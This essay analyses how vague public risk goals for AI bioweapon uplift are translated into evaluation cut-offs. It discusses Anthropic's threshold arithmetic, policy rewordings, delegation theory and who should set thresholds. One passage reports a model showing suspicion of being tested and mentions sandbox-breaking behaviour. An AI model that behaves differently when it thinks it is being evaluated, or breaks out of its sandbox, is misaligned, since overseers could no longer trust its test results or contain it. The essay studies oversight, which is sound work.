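Anthropic took the cut-offs from its analysis of the threat. A ratio of 5 or more, or a raw gain of 80 percentage points, would mean "significant additional risk". A ratio of 2.8 or less would mean the risk was acceptable. Results in between were undecided.

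### Checking the arithmetic

The control group scored 25%. To reach the upper cut-off, a model needed either five times that score, which is 125%, or 80 points more, which is 105%. If 100% was the highest possible mark, no model could have reached the cut-off in this trial. With that maximum, a model can reach it only when the control group scores 20% or less.

Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out the 125% puzzle a few weeks after the card appeared, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. They said the figure would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. They also couldn't tell where the cut-offs of 5 and 2.8 came from, and Anthropic had not published the rubric behind the 25%.

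The Opus 4 group scored 63%, close to the lower cut-off. It would have passed the cut-off by scoring more than 70%, which is 2.8 times the control group's 25%. But the ratio also depends on how well the control group happened to do. The next table keeps the Opus 4 score at 63% and varies only the control score, within the range Anthropic gave.

| Control group's score | Ratio for Opus 4 | Result under Anthropic's cut-offs |
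|---|---|---|
| 12% (25 − 13) | 5.3 | Significant additional risk |
| 20% | 3.2 | Undecided |
| 25% (as reported) | 2.5 | Acceptable |
| 38% (25 + 13) | 1.7 | Acceptable |

The same performance by the people using Opus 4 can therefore fall in any of the three zones, depending on the control group's average. If that average had been about 2.5 points lower, Opus 4 would have left the acceptable zone. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would reduce the average by that much.

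Anthropic doesn't define the "± 13" in its account of the trial, so the full range may exaggerate the uncertainty. If the figure is the spread between individuals, the group's average is more certain. For nine people, the usual formula divides 13 by the square root of 9, which gives about 4.3 points. Moving the control score by that much gives a ratio between about 2.1 and 3.0. That range no longer comes near 5, but it still includes 2.8. The Opus 4 group's score was also uncertain, which widens the range again.

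The raw gain is 51 points with a control score of 12% and 25 points with a control score of 38%, both well below the limit of 80. With the 12% control score, the ratio indicates significant risk but the gain does not.

Both results were acceptable under Anthropic's lower cut-off, but a rule that fails any model that doubles the control group's score would have failed Opus 4 and passed Sonnet 4. Both models comfortably exceeded Amazon's minimum gain, though Amazon's rule also requires statistical significance. A panel that had asked for "no meaningful uplift" might be surprised that its translator had accepted a score two and a half times the control group's.

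### What Anthropic did with the result

Anthropic decided that Opus 4's result, 2.53, was close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it released the model with those safeguards as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 under the lower standard.

Anthropic's reasoning depends on two kinds of test. "Rule-out" tests are meant to show that a model falls short of a dangerous capability, and "rule-in" tests, which are harder to pass, are meant to show that it has the capability. A model for which neither has been shown is in a middle zone. For Opus 4, the company put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe.

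Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4. Another test asked each model to design the steps for obtaining a virus, in two tasks. A score below 50% ruled the model out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, crossing the rule-in line on one task. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in line and left it at the lower standard.

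Other evidence supported treating the models differently. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and judged Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and Opus 4 clearly more capable. The decision looks reasonable given all the evidence, but nobody could have worked it out from the published cut-offs.

Anthropic acknowledged several weaknesses. It called written plans "substantially weaker proxies" for a real attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill, but said it had used a similar cut-off to be conservative. It didn't know how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the world, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. The Sonnet 4 group had used an early, probably less capable version of the model. Every participant, with or without Claude, had made critical errors. The Hong trial later that summer suggests the doubts about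 written plans were justified.

Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make a bioweapon. They still considered the safeguards "largely justified", because the tests couldn't rule out the danger. They objected that outsiders had to take the results on trust. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed rubric could help an attacker, but they doubted that this explained every omission. For example, publishing the maximum possible score would help nobody build a weapon, and it would let readers see whether the upper cut-off could have been reached.

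### From cut-offs to "notable capability"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, uses different terms, listing "benchmarks of notable capability" for its biological tests. Some of the numbers are the same as before but are used for a different purpose.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with people | Yes, with cut-offs at 2.8 and 5 | None |
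| Virus design tasks | Above 80% indicates that the model has crossed the ASL-3 threshold; scored 83% and 72% | Above 80% is notable; scored 80.2% and 87.2% |
| Virology questions (experts average 22.1%) | Matching experts reaches the threshold; exceeded | Matching experts is notable; scored 59% |
| Decision | ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | ASL-3 safeguards; threshold for novel weapons not crossed |

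The numbers changed partly because models became more capable. By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as able to give beginners significant help with known weapons, a threshold it now calls CB-1, and was already applying the ASL-3 safeguards. It argued that once the safeguards are in place, deciding whether a model has crossed the line matters less. That is fair if the line's only purpose is to trigger those safeguards, but a citizen panel may have wanted something else from it. Under Anthropic's working assumption, Opus 5 breaks the panel's limit if the goal is read literally, though on a looser reading the limit may hold if the filters work well. Anthropic described the remaining risk as low but "not negligible".

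It was unclear whether Opus 5 had reached the next threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic had two automated tests for it, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model received RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of others, and designed new sequences that should score highly. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. Anthropic set one benchmark at their 75th percentile and another at the level of the best performer. Opus 5 exceeded the lower benchmark on both prediction and design. In the other test, Opus 5 had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and it again exceeded the benchmark.

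Anthropic called these tests "necessary but insufficient" signs of the ability to design new biological sequences. Exceeding their thresholds could not settle whether Opus 5 had that ability, and Anthropic had no other test that could. It did not run an uplift trial or ask experts to probe the model, reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model it had already judged to be below CB-2.

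Most of the argument depends on that comparison, and the evidence for it is mixed. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of the automated tests. As evidence on the other side, Anthropic cited a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a campaign to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. The experiment is informative about how the model behaves on long projects, but it consisted of only three runs, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the experiment at scale.

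Anthropic had already stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the threshold. The company explained that predefined tests can miss new risks and can be stricter than the real threshold of concern, and that the best tests change so often that it was impractical for the Board to approve them in advance. The 2025 cut-offs were therefore part of the evidence for one decision, not a standing rule that the next model had to meet.

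Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. The company wrote that it could not yet say in detail which evaluations would show that a threshold had been passed. It admitted that, with this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It hoped that outside bodies would eventually judge the arguments.

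Models had overtaken the experts on the virology questions before Opus 4, so the test could no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. That is a strong technical reason for flexibility, but a panel's translator who followed the same practice could wait until after seeing the result to tell the panel what counts as a failure.

### How Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the development work of moderately resourced state programmes. The company changed this wording in February 2026 and again three months later.

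| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 (wording introduced in May) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them to make or obtain weapons and use them | Replaces scarce expertise, so that the team can do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
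| How bad the weapon could be | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

According to footnotes in the later version, a "small number" could mean hundreds, and "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose a model let an expert team finish a weapon in six months instead of two years, but the team still had to hire a leading specialist. The February wording would probably cover that as significant help, but the May wording would not, because the model had not replaced the specialist. Under the May wording, speed, better planning and fewer failed experiments count only if together they remove the need for rare expertise.

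Anthropic (2026) explained in its list of policy changes that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new version names the barrier that Anthropic thinks matters most, and an evaluator can ask a specialist whether a model's work could replace their own. The phrase "significantly help" gives an evaluator much less guidance.

The dispute was over what to call the change. The revised policy took effect on 26 May 2026, two days before the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company policies, quotes the card's passage on the new threshold in its record *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always intended, and believed that its earlier arguments for why a model fell short of the threshold would also work under the new definition.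 ConductAtlas observed that this let the company keep its past conclusions without repeating the analysis.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold was strictly harder to cross and that the company had weakened its policy. He noted that the company called the change a revision in the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reaches the same conclusion and adds that Opus 4.8 outperformed an earlier Mythos model on two of the chemical and biological tests, which weakens the case for skipping new ones.

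The critics are right that the July wording requires more of the model, but "strictly harder" goes a little too far because the severity requirement was lowered. A model that could replace a top specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the July wording but not February's "far beyond" standard. Anthropic's claim that old arguments carry over is plausible for the capability requirement, because a model that gave expert teams no significant help could hardly have replaced their scarcest member. The claim fails for the lower severity requirement, because an argument about weapons far worse than COVID-19 may not apply to weapons that only equal it.

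By August the company's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the change as an "updated threshold". Whatever the change is called, a translator who defines a limit more precisely will nearly always move it, because some models will then fall on the other side of the line. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

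Anthropic did put a number on a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research itself, but has had to revise it repeatedly. In February 2026 the test was whether a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, critics could check the company against the number, and they soon did so.

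### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic used human experts again for its most capable models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it combined expert exercises with automated tests and concluded that the model did not cross the revised CB-2 threshold. Outside researchers who reviewed the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it.

The reviewers were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached its conclusion. It rested mainly on experts finding that the model lacked strategic judgement and good ideas, and the reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have been involved. Only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that the automated RNA test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the resources. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of the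 model to check for other risks, but it had disclosed no outside check for chemical and biological weapons.

These criticisms concern different problems. Recruiting more experts would make the judgement less dependent on a few people, but Anthropic would still choose the experts and decide what to conclude from their opinions. An outside check would address that, provided the checker saw the unpublished evidence.

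Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. In one exercise, some teams used it on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and others on a problem involving rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage one and 14 in the rare-earth one said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of its ideas.

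If the teams used the whole 16 hours, or two working days, these estimates imply that Mythos 5.2 made the work about 7.5 times as fast and Opus 5.5 about 4.2 times. A translator who had set a limit of five times on speed would have passed Opus 5.5 and failed Mythos 5.2. Both models would have passed a limit on feasibility. Anthropic set no such speed limit, and there are reasons to distrust these figures, since they come from graders' guesses rather than a comparison group. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have done so. He had watched the scores rise a little with each model, and he doubted that the method would catch the decisive one in advance.

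He disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate was for a somewhat more advanced internal model, and faster research isn't the same as faster overall progress. Still, because the figure of 2 was published, he could use evidence to dispute the decision. No figure had been published for biology, so he could only ask for one.

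Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in this model's outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also makes a low score on any of the automated tests harder to trust.

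### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

In 2025 OpenAI's threshold for help with biological weapons was worded much like Anthropic's, apart from the year of the baseline. The companies differed more in how they tested. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro even less comprehensive. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such tests are easy to repeat and to compare between companies, and a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger. But models had nearly reached the top score on most of them, and high scores are hard to interpret.

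Each company also ran its private tests only on its own models, so outsiders couldn't tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability. A panel that wanted one limit for the whole industry couldn't have applied Anthropic's 2.8 to OpenAI, because it would have needed the same trial and rubric for both. Four of the eight developers that Ho and Berg examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological evaluations by June 2025.

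In December 2025 the research group SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic the highest overall mark, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Their limits relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

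The scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, and the researchers warn that practice may be better or worse than the document. The scores also involve judgement and predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. But a company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. They argue that an explicit risk tolerance would make such weakening visible, because readers could compare the old figure with the new one.

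California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it, though what counts as a breach remains unclear. A company can hardly breach a promise to keep risk "acceptable" when it also decides what is acceptable, so the law gives cautious developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

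## Does the translator end up with the real power?

Developers now decide both how much risk is acceptable and which test results show that the risk is too high. If a citizen panel took over the first decision and left the second to experts, it might gain a lot of control or very little, depending on how much of the second decision is really technical and how closely the panel can follow the experts' work.

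### Ends for citizens, means for experts

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) argues that citizens should choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state should work to achieve those aims. He argues that a society as divided as ours cannot agree on who the experts in choosing its aims would be, but that people can rely on experts for the means, as they already rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce. *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, summarises his argument that citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to choose the means.

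On this view, a panel sets the limit and experts write the test. But Christiano requires citizens' choices to be definite enough to guide policy and to cover trade-offs as well as aims. "No meaningful uplift to novice bioweapon makers" states an aim but no trade-off, since it doesn't specify how many useful models the panel would delay to stop one dangerous one. Citizens must also have reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing their aims, partly so that they can rethink those aims when they see the results.

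In the passage the blog post quotes, legislators, whom voters can remove, devise the means. A panel, though, would more likely hand its goal to company staff, officials or contractors, whom it can't remove. Christiano's argument supports delegating to people who have to answer to citizens in some way, and a panel's translators may not have to.

### How much evidence is enough

The split also assumes that experts can do their part without deciding how much danger to accept. Philosophers of science have disputed this since the middle of the last century. Richard Rudner gave the standard argument in 1953, and Henschen sets it out in steps in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and to accept one they must decide that its probability is high enough. How high is high enough depends on value judgements, so scientists make value judgements as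 part of their work. The argument is now known by Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", which means the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

In Rudner's examples, people should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. They can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on weaker evidence, because a bad buckle does little harm. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

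The translator of a bioweapon goal must also decide how sure to be before accepting the hypothesis that "this model does not meaningfully help novices." In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the same models passed or failed depending on which side had the burden of proof. No fact about biology could have settled which side should bear it.

Richard Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, he argued, then accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. Scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. This lets people use one result for several decisions. A 10% chance that a model doubles novices' success might be tolerable if only a few vetted laboratories can use it and intolerable if anyone can download it. A report that gave only the verdict "accepted" would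 leave out the probability needed for both decisions.

Gregor Betz, a later defender of value-free science, recommends that experts hedge by weakening a claim until the evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt, whatever anyone's values are. For the Hong trial, cautious and bold readers could both accept a hedged finding that gave the whole range of effects consistent with the data, from a large drop in novices' success to more than a doubling.

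Both replies are good advice for the last step of an evaluation. An expert who reports a probability or a range, rather than only a verdict, returns the choice of cut-off to the panel, or to an official acting on its instructions. But the expert can report every probability honestly and still settle the outcome by choosing which quantity to estimate. The 85.5% figure in the Hong trial is the chance of some benefit on a typical laboratory task. The chance of a doubling of success would be lower, and the figure for written answers to biology problems would be different.

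Heather Douglas, whose work revived the debate in 2000, extended inductive risk to these earlier steps, such as choosing a method and classifying ambiguous data. The legal scholar Ryan Budish (2021) argues in *AI's Risky Business* that the choice of risk framework in AI policy determines which evidence and harms count and which experts are heard. Some frameworks recognise only risks that people can calculate, while others rely on discussion among those affected. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2025) argue in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that when governments regulate through technical design, policy decisions disappear into technical detail, where the public can't scrutinise them.

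Experts could extend Jeffrey's reply by reporting several measures side by side. This takes little extra work when the measures come from the same data, as a ratio and a difference do. It takes far more when each measure needs its own laboratory trial, so somebody will usually have to choose in advance what to measure.

### Formal and real authority

A panel can overrule a translator whose choices it dislikes, but that right may not give it control over the tests. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and explains how someone can have the first without the second. A boss can reverse anything a subordinate proposes, but a boss who knows little about the options will usually approve the proposal for fear of picking something worse.

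In their model, a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her, each try to find out which of several projects is best. Here the principal is the panel, the agent is the translator and the projects are possible criteria. The panel finds out with probability E and the translator with probability e. If the panel knows, it chooses the criterion it prefers, but if only the translator knows, the panel approves the translator's proposal. The translator therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − E) × e.

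A panel that meets for a few weekends might have a 10% chance of understanding the options, while a translator who works on them full time has an 80% chance. The translator decides when they understand the options and the panel doesn't, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If better briefing raised the panel's chance to 50%, this would fall to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. After the panel goes home, its chance is zero, so the translator decides whenever they have worked out an answer, which is 80% of the time.

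However, closer supervision gives the translator less reason to put effort into studying the options, because the panel is more likely to overrule the result. Aghion and Tirole write the agent's choice of effort as (1 − E) × b = g′(e), where b is what the agent gains from getting their preferred project and g′(e) is the added burden of a little more effort. When E rises, the left side shrinks and the agent puts in less effort.

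The figures in the table assume that the cost of effort rises with its square, which makes e proportional to 1 − E. The last two rows show how good the result is for the panel, on a scale where its preferred criterion is 1 and having no criterion is 0. They leave out the cost of the panel's time. "Congruence" is the average value the panel gets, on the same scale, when the translator's preferred criterion wins.

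| | Light supervision | Close supervision, same effort | Close supervision, reduced effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel informed (E) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Translator informed (e) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Translator decides | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Nobody is informed | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Value to the panel, congruence 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Value to the panel, congruence 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

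The panel does better by supervising closely when the translator's interests often differ from its own, even though the translator then works less. Close supervision leaves the panel slightly worse off if the translator nearly always wants what the panel wants. Under these assumptions, it stops benefiting the panel once congruence, the degree to which their interests align, rises above about 0.8. A developer's own staff probably fall well below that, because their employer gains when a model passes.

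Aghion and Tirole add that an agent may withhold information. In their model, a subordinate helps the principal investigate only if they expect to gain more from her being informed than from her staying uninformed. If the panel stays uninformed, a translator who is 80% likely to be informed has an 80% chance of getting their own preferred criterion. They will therefore share useful background only if the panel's preferred criterion would bring them more than 80% of the benefit of their own. A translator whom the panel couldn't overrule would always want it to be well informed, but the panel would have given up the decision.

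The loss of effort occurs only when nobody knows at the outset which choices are bad. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes people behave better. A panel could make some of the translator's work subject to this ordinary kind of monitoring by ruling out certain choices beforehand, such as a baseline that includes last year's AI models. Even a panel that understands little else could refuse to approve any criterion until the translator had shown that it avoided those choices.

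The model simplifies by assuming a single principal who stays in post and an agent who ignores bonuses and fines, whereas panel members may disagree about which criterion they prefer. It still explains why a promise to obey the panel may give it less power than it seems to. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank public processes by how much power they transfer. At level 1 the process only informs an authority, which interprets the result as it wishes. At level 2 the public's output is specific enough to implement directly, though the authority may veto it by a process fixed in advance, and at level 3 it is binding. If a government promised level 3 but received a sentence about meaningful uplift, somebody would still have to interpret the sentence, so the arrangement would work much more like level 1.

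Power can also shift to whoever keeps paying attention. Christiano borrows the economist Anthony Downs's idea that politicians respond more to affluent voters because they know those voters are watching. Developers will read every draft of a criterion that could block their products, but by then most panel members will have gone back to their jobs.

### The case for trusting the experts

Delegation on this scale is normal. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, note that regulatory theorists widely regard shared responsibility between public and private bodies as inevitable in a complex world. Passengers don't choose the fatigue tests for aircraft wings, and few feel that engineers have taken a political decision away from them. Christiano points out that people give wrong answers about products they use a third to two thirds of the time, and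 still get what they want from those products. He thinks what matters is whether society is organised so that the cues people rely on tend to be good.

If aviation engineers translate "safe enough" badly, aircraft crash and the public finds out. A bad translation of a bioweapon goal may produce no visible sign until an attack, and even then investigators may be unable to tell what the model contributed. Christiano's requirement of reasonable confidence is therefore much harder to meet for AI than for aircraft. The comparison with aviation supports delegation only where something other than a visible disaster can expose a bad criterion.

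The facts also leave the translator less freedom than the argument about hidden power suggests. Testers can't use real weapons, a critic could have challenged Anthropic's upper cut-off of 2025 on arithmetic alone, and questions that every model answers well can't show which models are dangerous. After ruling out such options, a translator may have only a handful of workable criteria left.

Lay members can also overreach. A panel might demand proof that a model gives novices no help at all, which no trial, however large, can provide because every estimate has a margin of error. It might also require developers to rule out a doubling of novices' success with a trial as small as the Hong one, which would fail nearly every model, including harmless ones. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an authority to a public process can be risky when the participants are poorly informed.

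These are good reasons to let experts decide which criteria are feasible, but not to let them choose among feasible criteria that would give different verdicts. That choice is where the dispute about power has practical consequences.

### When acceptable translations disagree

The dispute can be tested case by case, by checking the model against every criterion the panel would accept as faithful to its goal. If the model passes all of them or fails all of them, the translator's choice among them made no difference. If it passes some and fails others, whoever chose the criterion decided the case, whether or not they meant to.

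Anthropic published enough about its May 2025 planning trial to try this. The table takes the average scores at face value. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the control group (17 points more), and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high (38 points more).

| Criterion | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails if it at least doubles the control group's score | Pass | Fail |
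| Fails if it adds ten points or more | Fail | Fail |
| Fails if it raises the score more than 2.8 times (Anthropic's lower cut-off) | Pass | Pass |

If the panel would accept only the first two criteria, the translator's choice between them did not affect the result for Opus 4, which fails both. The choice determined the result for Sonnet 4, which passes one and fails the other. If the panel would also accept the third criterion, the translator's choice determined the result for both models. The translator's power therefore depends on the model, and it grows with the vagueness of the goal, because a vaguer goal admits more criteria.

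A split also shows officials which question to take back to the citizens. For Sonnet 4, they would need to ask whether the panel cares about the ratio or the number of points, a question members could discuss without knowing any biology.

Members have to say which criteria they accept before they see the verdicts, or they may choose the criterion that gives the answer they want. Someone independent of the translator should add criteria to the list, since a translator could leave out an inconvenient one. The test should check whether any acceptable criterion gives a different verdict, rather than count how many criteria pass a model, because anyone could tip the count by adding near-copies of one rule.

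Agreement among the criteria can also mislead, because all three in the table use the same written plans, marked against the same rubric, and would share any flaw in them. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a laboratory trial of the same generation of models might have led to the opposite conclusion. It makes sense to start with variations that analysts can easily apply to data they already have, such as a different cut-off, burden of proof or way of counting uplift. If the results differ, the translator already has a decision to hand back. Testing different novices or a different stage of the work would usually need a new trial.

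### The argument over the EU AI Act

European lawmakers faced the same problem in drafting the AI Act. Article 9 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. It required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and to ensure that any remaining risk "is judged acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino asked who would judge this. By default, developers would certify their own systems, usually against technical standards written by European standards organisations. Engineers and companies would therefore decide how much risk was acceptable for society.

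Medical device regulation suggests that a rule to reduce risk "as far as possible" still leaves a great deal to judgement. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers weigh costs when reducing risk, and it later helped to clarify that they should not take economic considerations into account. The bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew where to stop, because a manufacturer can always add one more precaution. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, and the value judgements continued where the public was less likely to see them.

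Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done enough, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI. They argued that this cedes important public policy matters to standards bodies and current industry practice. As an example of industry practice, they cited Google, which announced that, to keep up with OpenAI, it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept.

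They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which asked whether risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and brought in outside experts and stakeholders "when relevant". A reasonableness standard requires openly weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and the benefits a system would lose. They concede that companies have an interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs, so they suggest a rule, familiar in risk management, that excuses a developer from a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

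They were writing in 2023 about drafts, and about systems with narrower uses than frontier models. Their reasoning still applies because it concerns the word "acceptable" more than the technology. They conclude that judgements of acceptable risk need meaningful input from the people affected and guidance from regulators who have political legitimacy. Input from the people affected is harder to arrange. Civil society groups that want to help write European standards are short of money, face restrictive rules on who may take part, and have little influence when they do.

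## Who could do the translating

The translator could work for the developer, a government, a standards committee, a private auditing firm or the panel itself. In each case, the translator would answer to different people and have different access to the model. Some bodies that seem suited to the job only check whether a developer has followed its own criteria. The table compares the arrangements as of late 2026. The last row is hypothetical, since no published account describes a citizens' panel on AI hiring its own experts to write tests.

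| Candidate | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they can see | Who can overrule them | Do they write criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The company | The company | Everything | Executives and the board | Yes |
| UK and US government testers | The government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Ministers or the administration | They design tests, usually without a pass mark |
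| European standards committees | National standards bodies | Mostly the members' employers | No right to test a model | National bodies, by vote, and the European Commission | Yes, mainly for "high-risk" systems |
| California's verification organisations | The state designates them and developers choose among them | Probably the developer | What the developer agrees to share | The state, by withdrawing the designation | Yes, they propose their own |
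| Illinois's auditors | The developer | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | No one changes their findings, but only the attorney general can bring a case | No |
| The panel's own experts | The panel | Public money or a levy | Whatever a law or agreement grants | The panel | Yes |

### Developers

A developer's staff can run a model without its safeguards, read the private results and see where earlier tests went wrong. They have done most of the translating so far, including Anthropic's 2025 cut-offs and the Amazon team's definition of "material" uplift. When a model changes shortly before release, they can adjust a test faster than any outsider.

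They also have the most at stake in the result. A strict criterion that delays a release costs the company sales, while most of the harm from a lax one would fall on other people. The resulting bias needn't be dishonest. A scientist choosing between a ratio and a difference, or between the internet of 2021 and the internet of today, can defend either choice, but colleagues will probably object more to the one that blocks the product.

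In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies then have to show that their products meet it. In American food regulation, for example, official limits on pesticide residues apply to every producer in the same category. They contrast these industries with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves.

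They also found that governments often introduced such rules surprisingly late, after an accident. The United States adopted safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures that decade. Developers' control of AI thresholds may therefore be a normal early stage rather than a considered choice. The comparison is limited, though, because food regulators have established laboratory methods for measuring residues, while nobody has one for measuring uplift, and AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

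### What experts told the OECD

In 2024 the OECD and researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked specialists who should set thresholds for advanced AI. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and about 127 answered this question (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

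| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| A group of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the survey's 98 statements, the statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54). Participants also agreed that companies might play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

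Experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model exceeds a threshold. Using any third-party auditor, accredited or not, scored only 0.46. Experts therefore cared about the auditor's accreditation as well as its independence.

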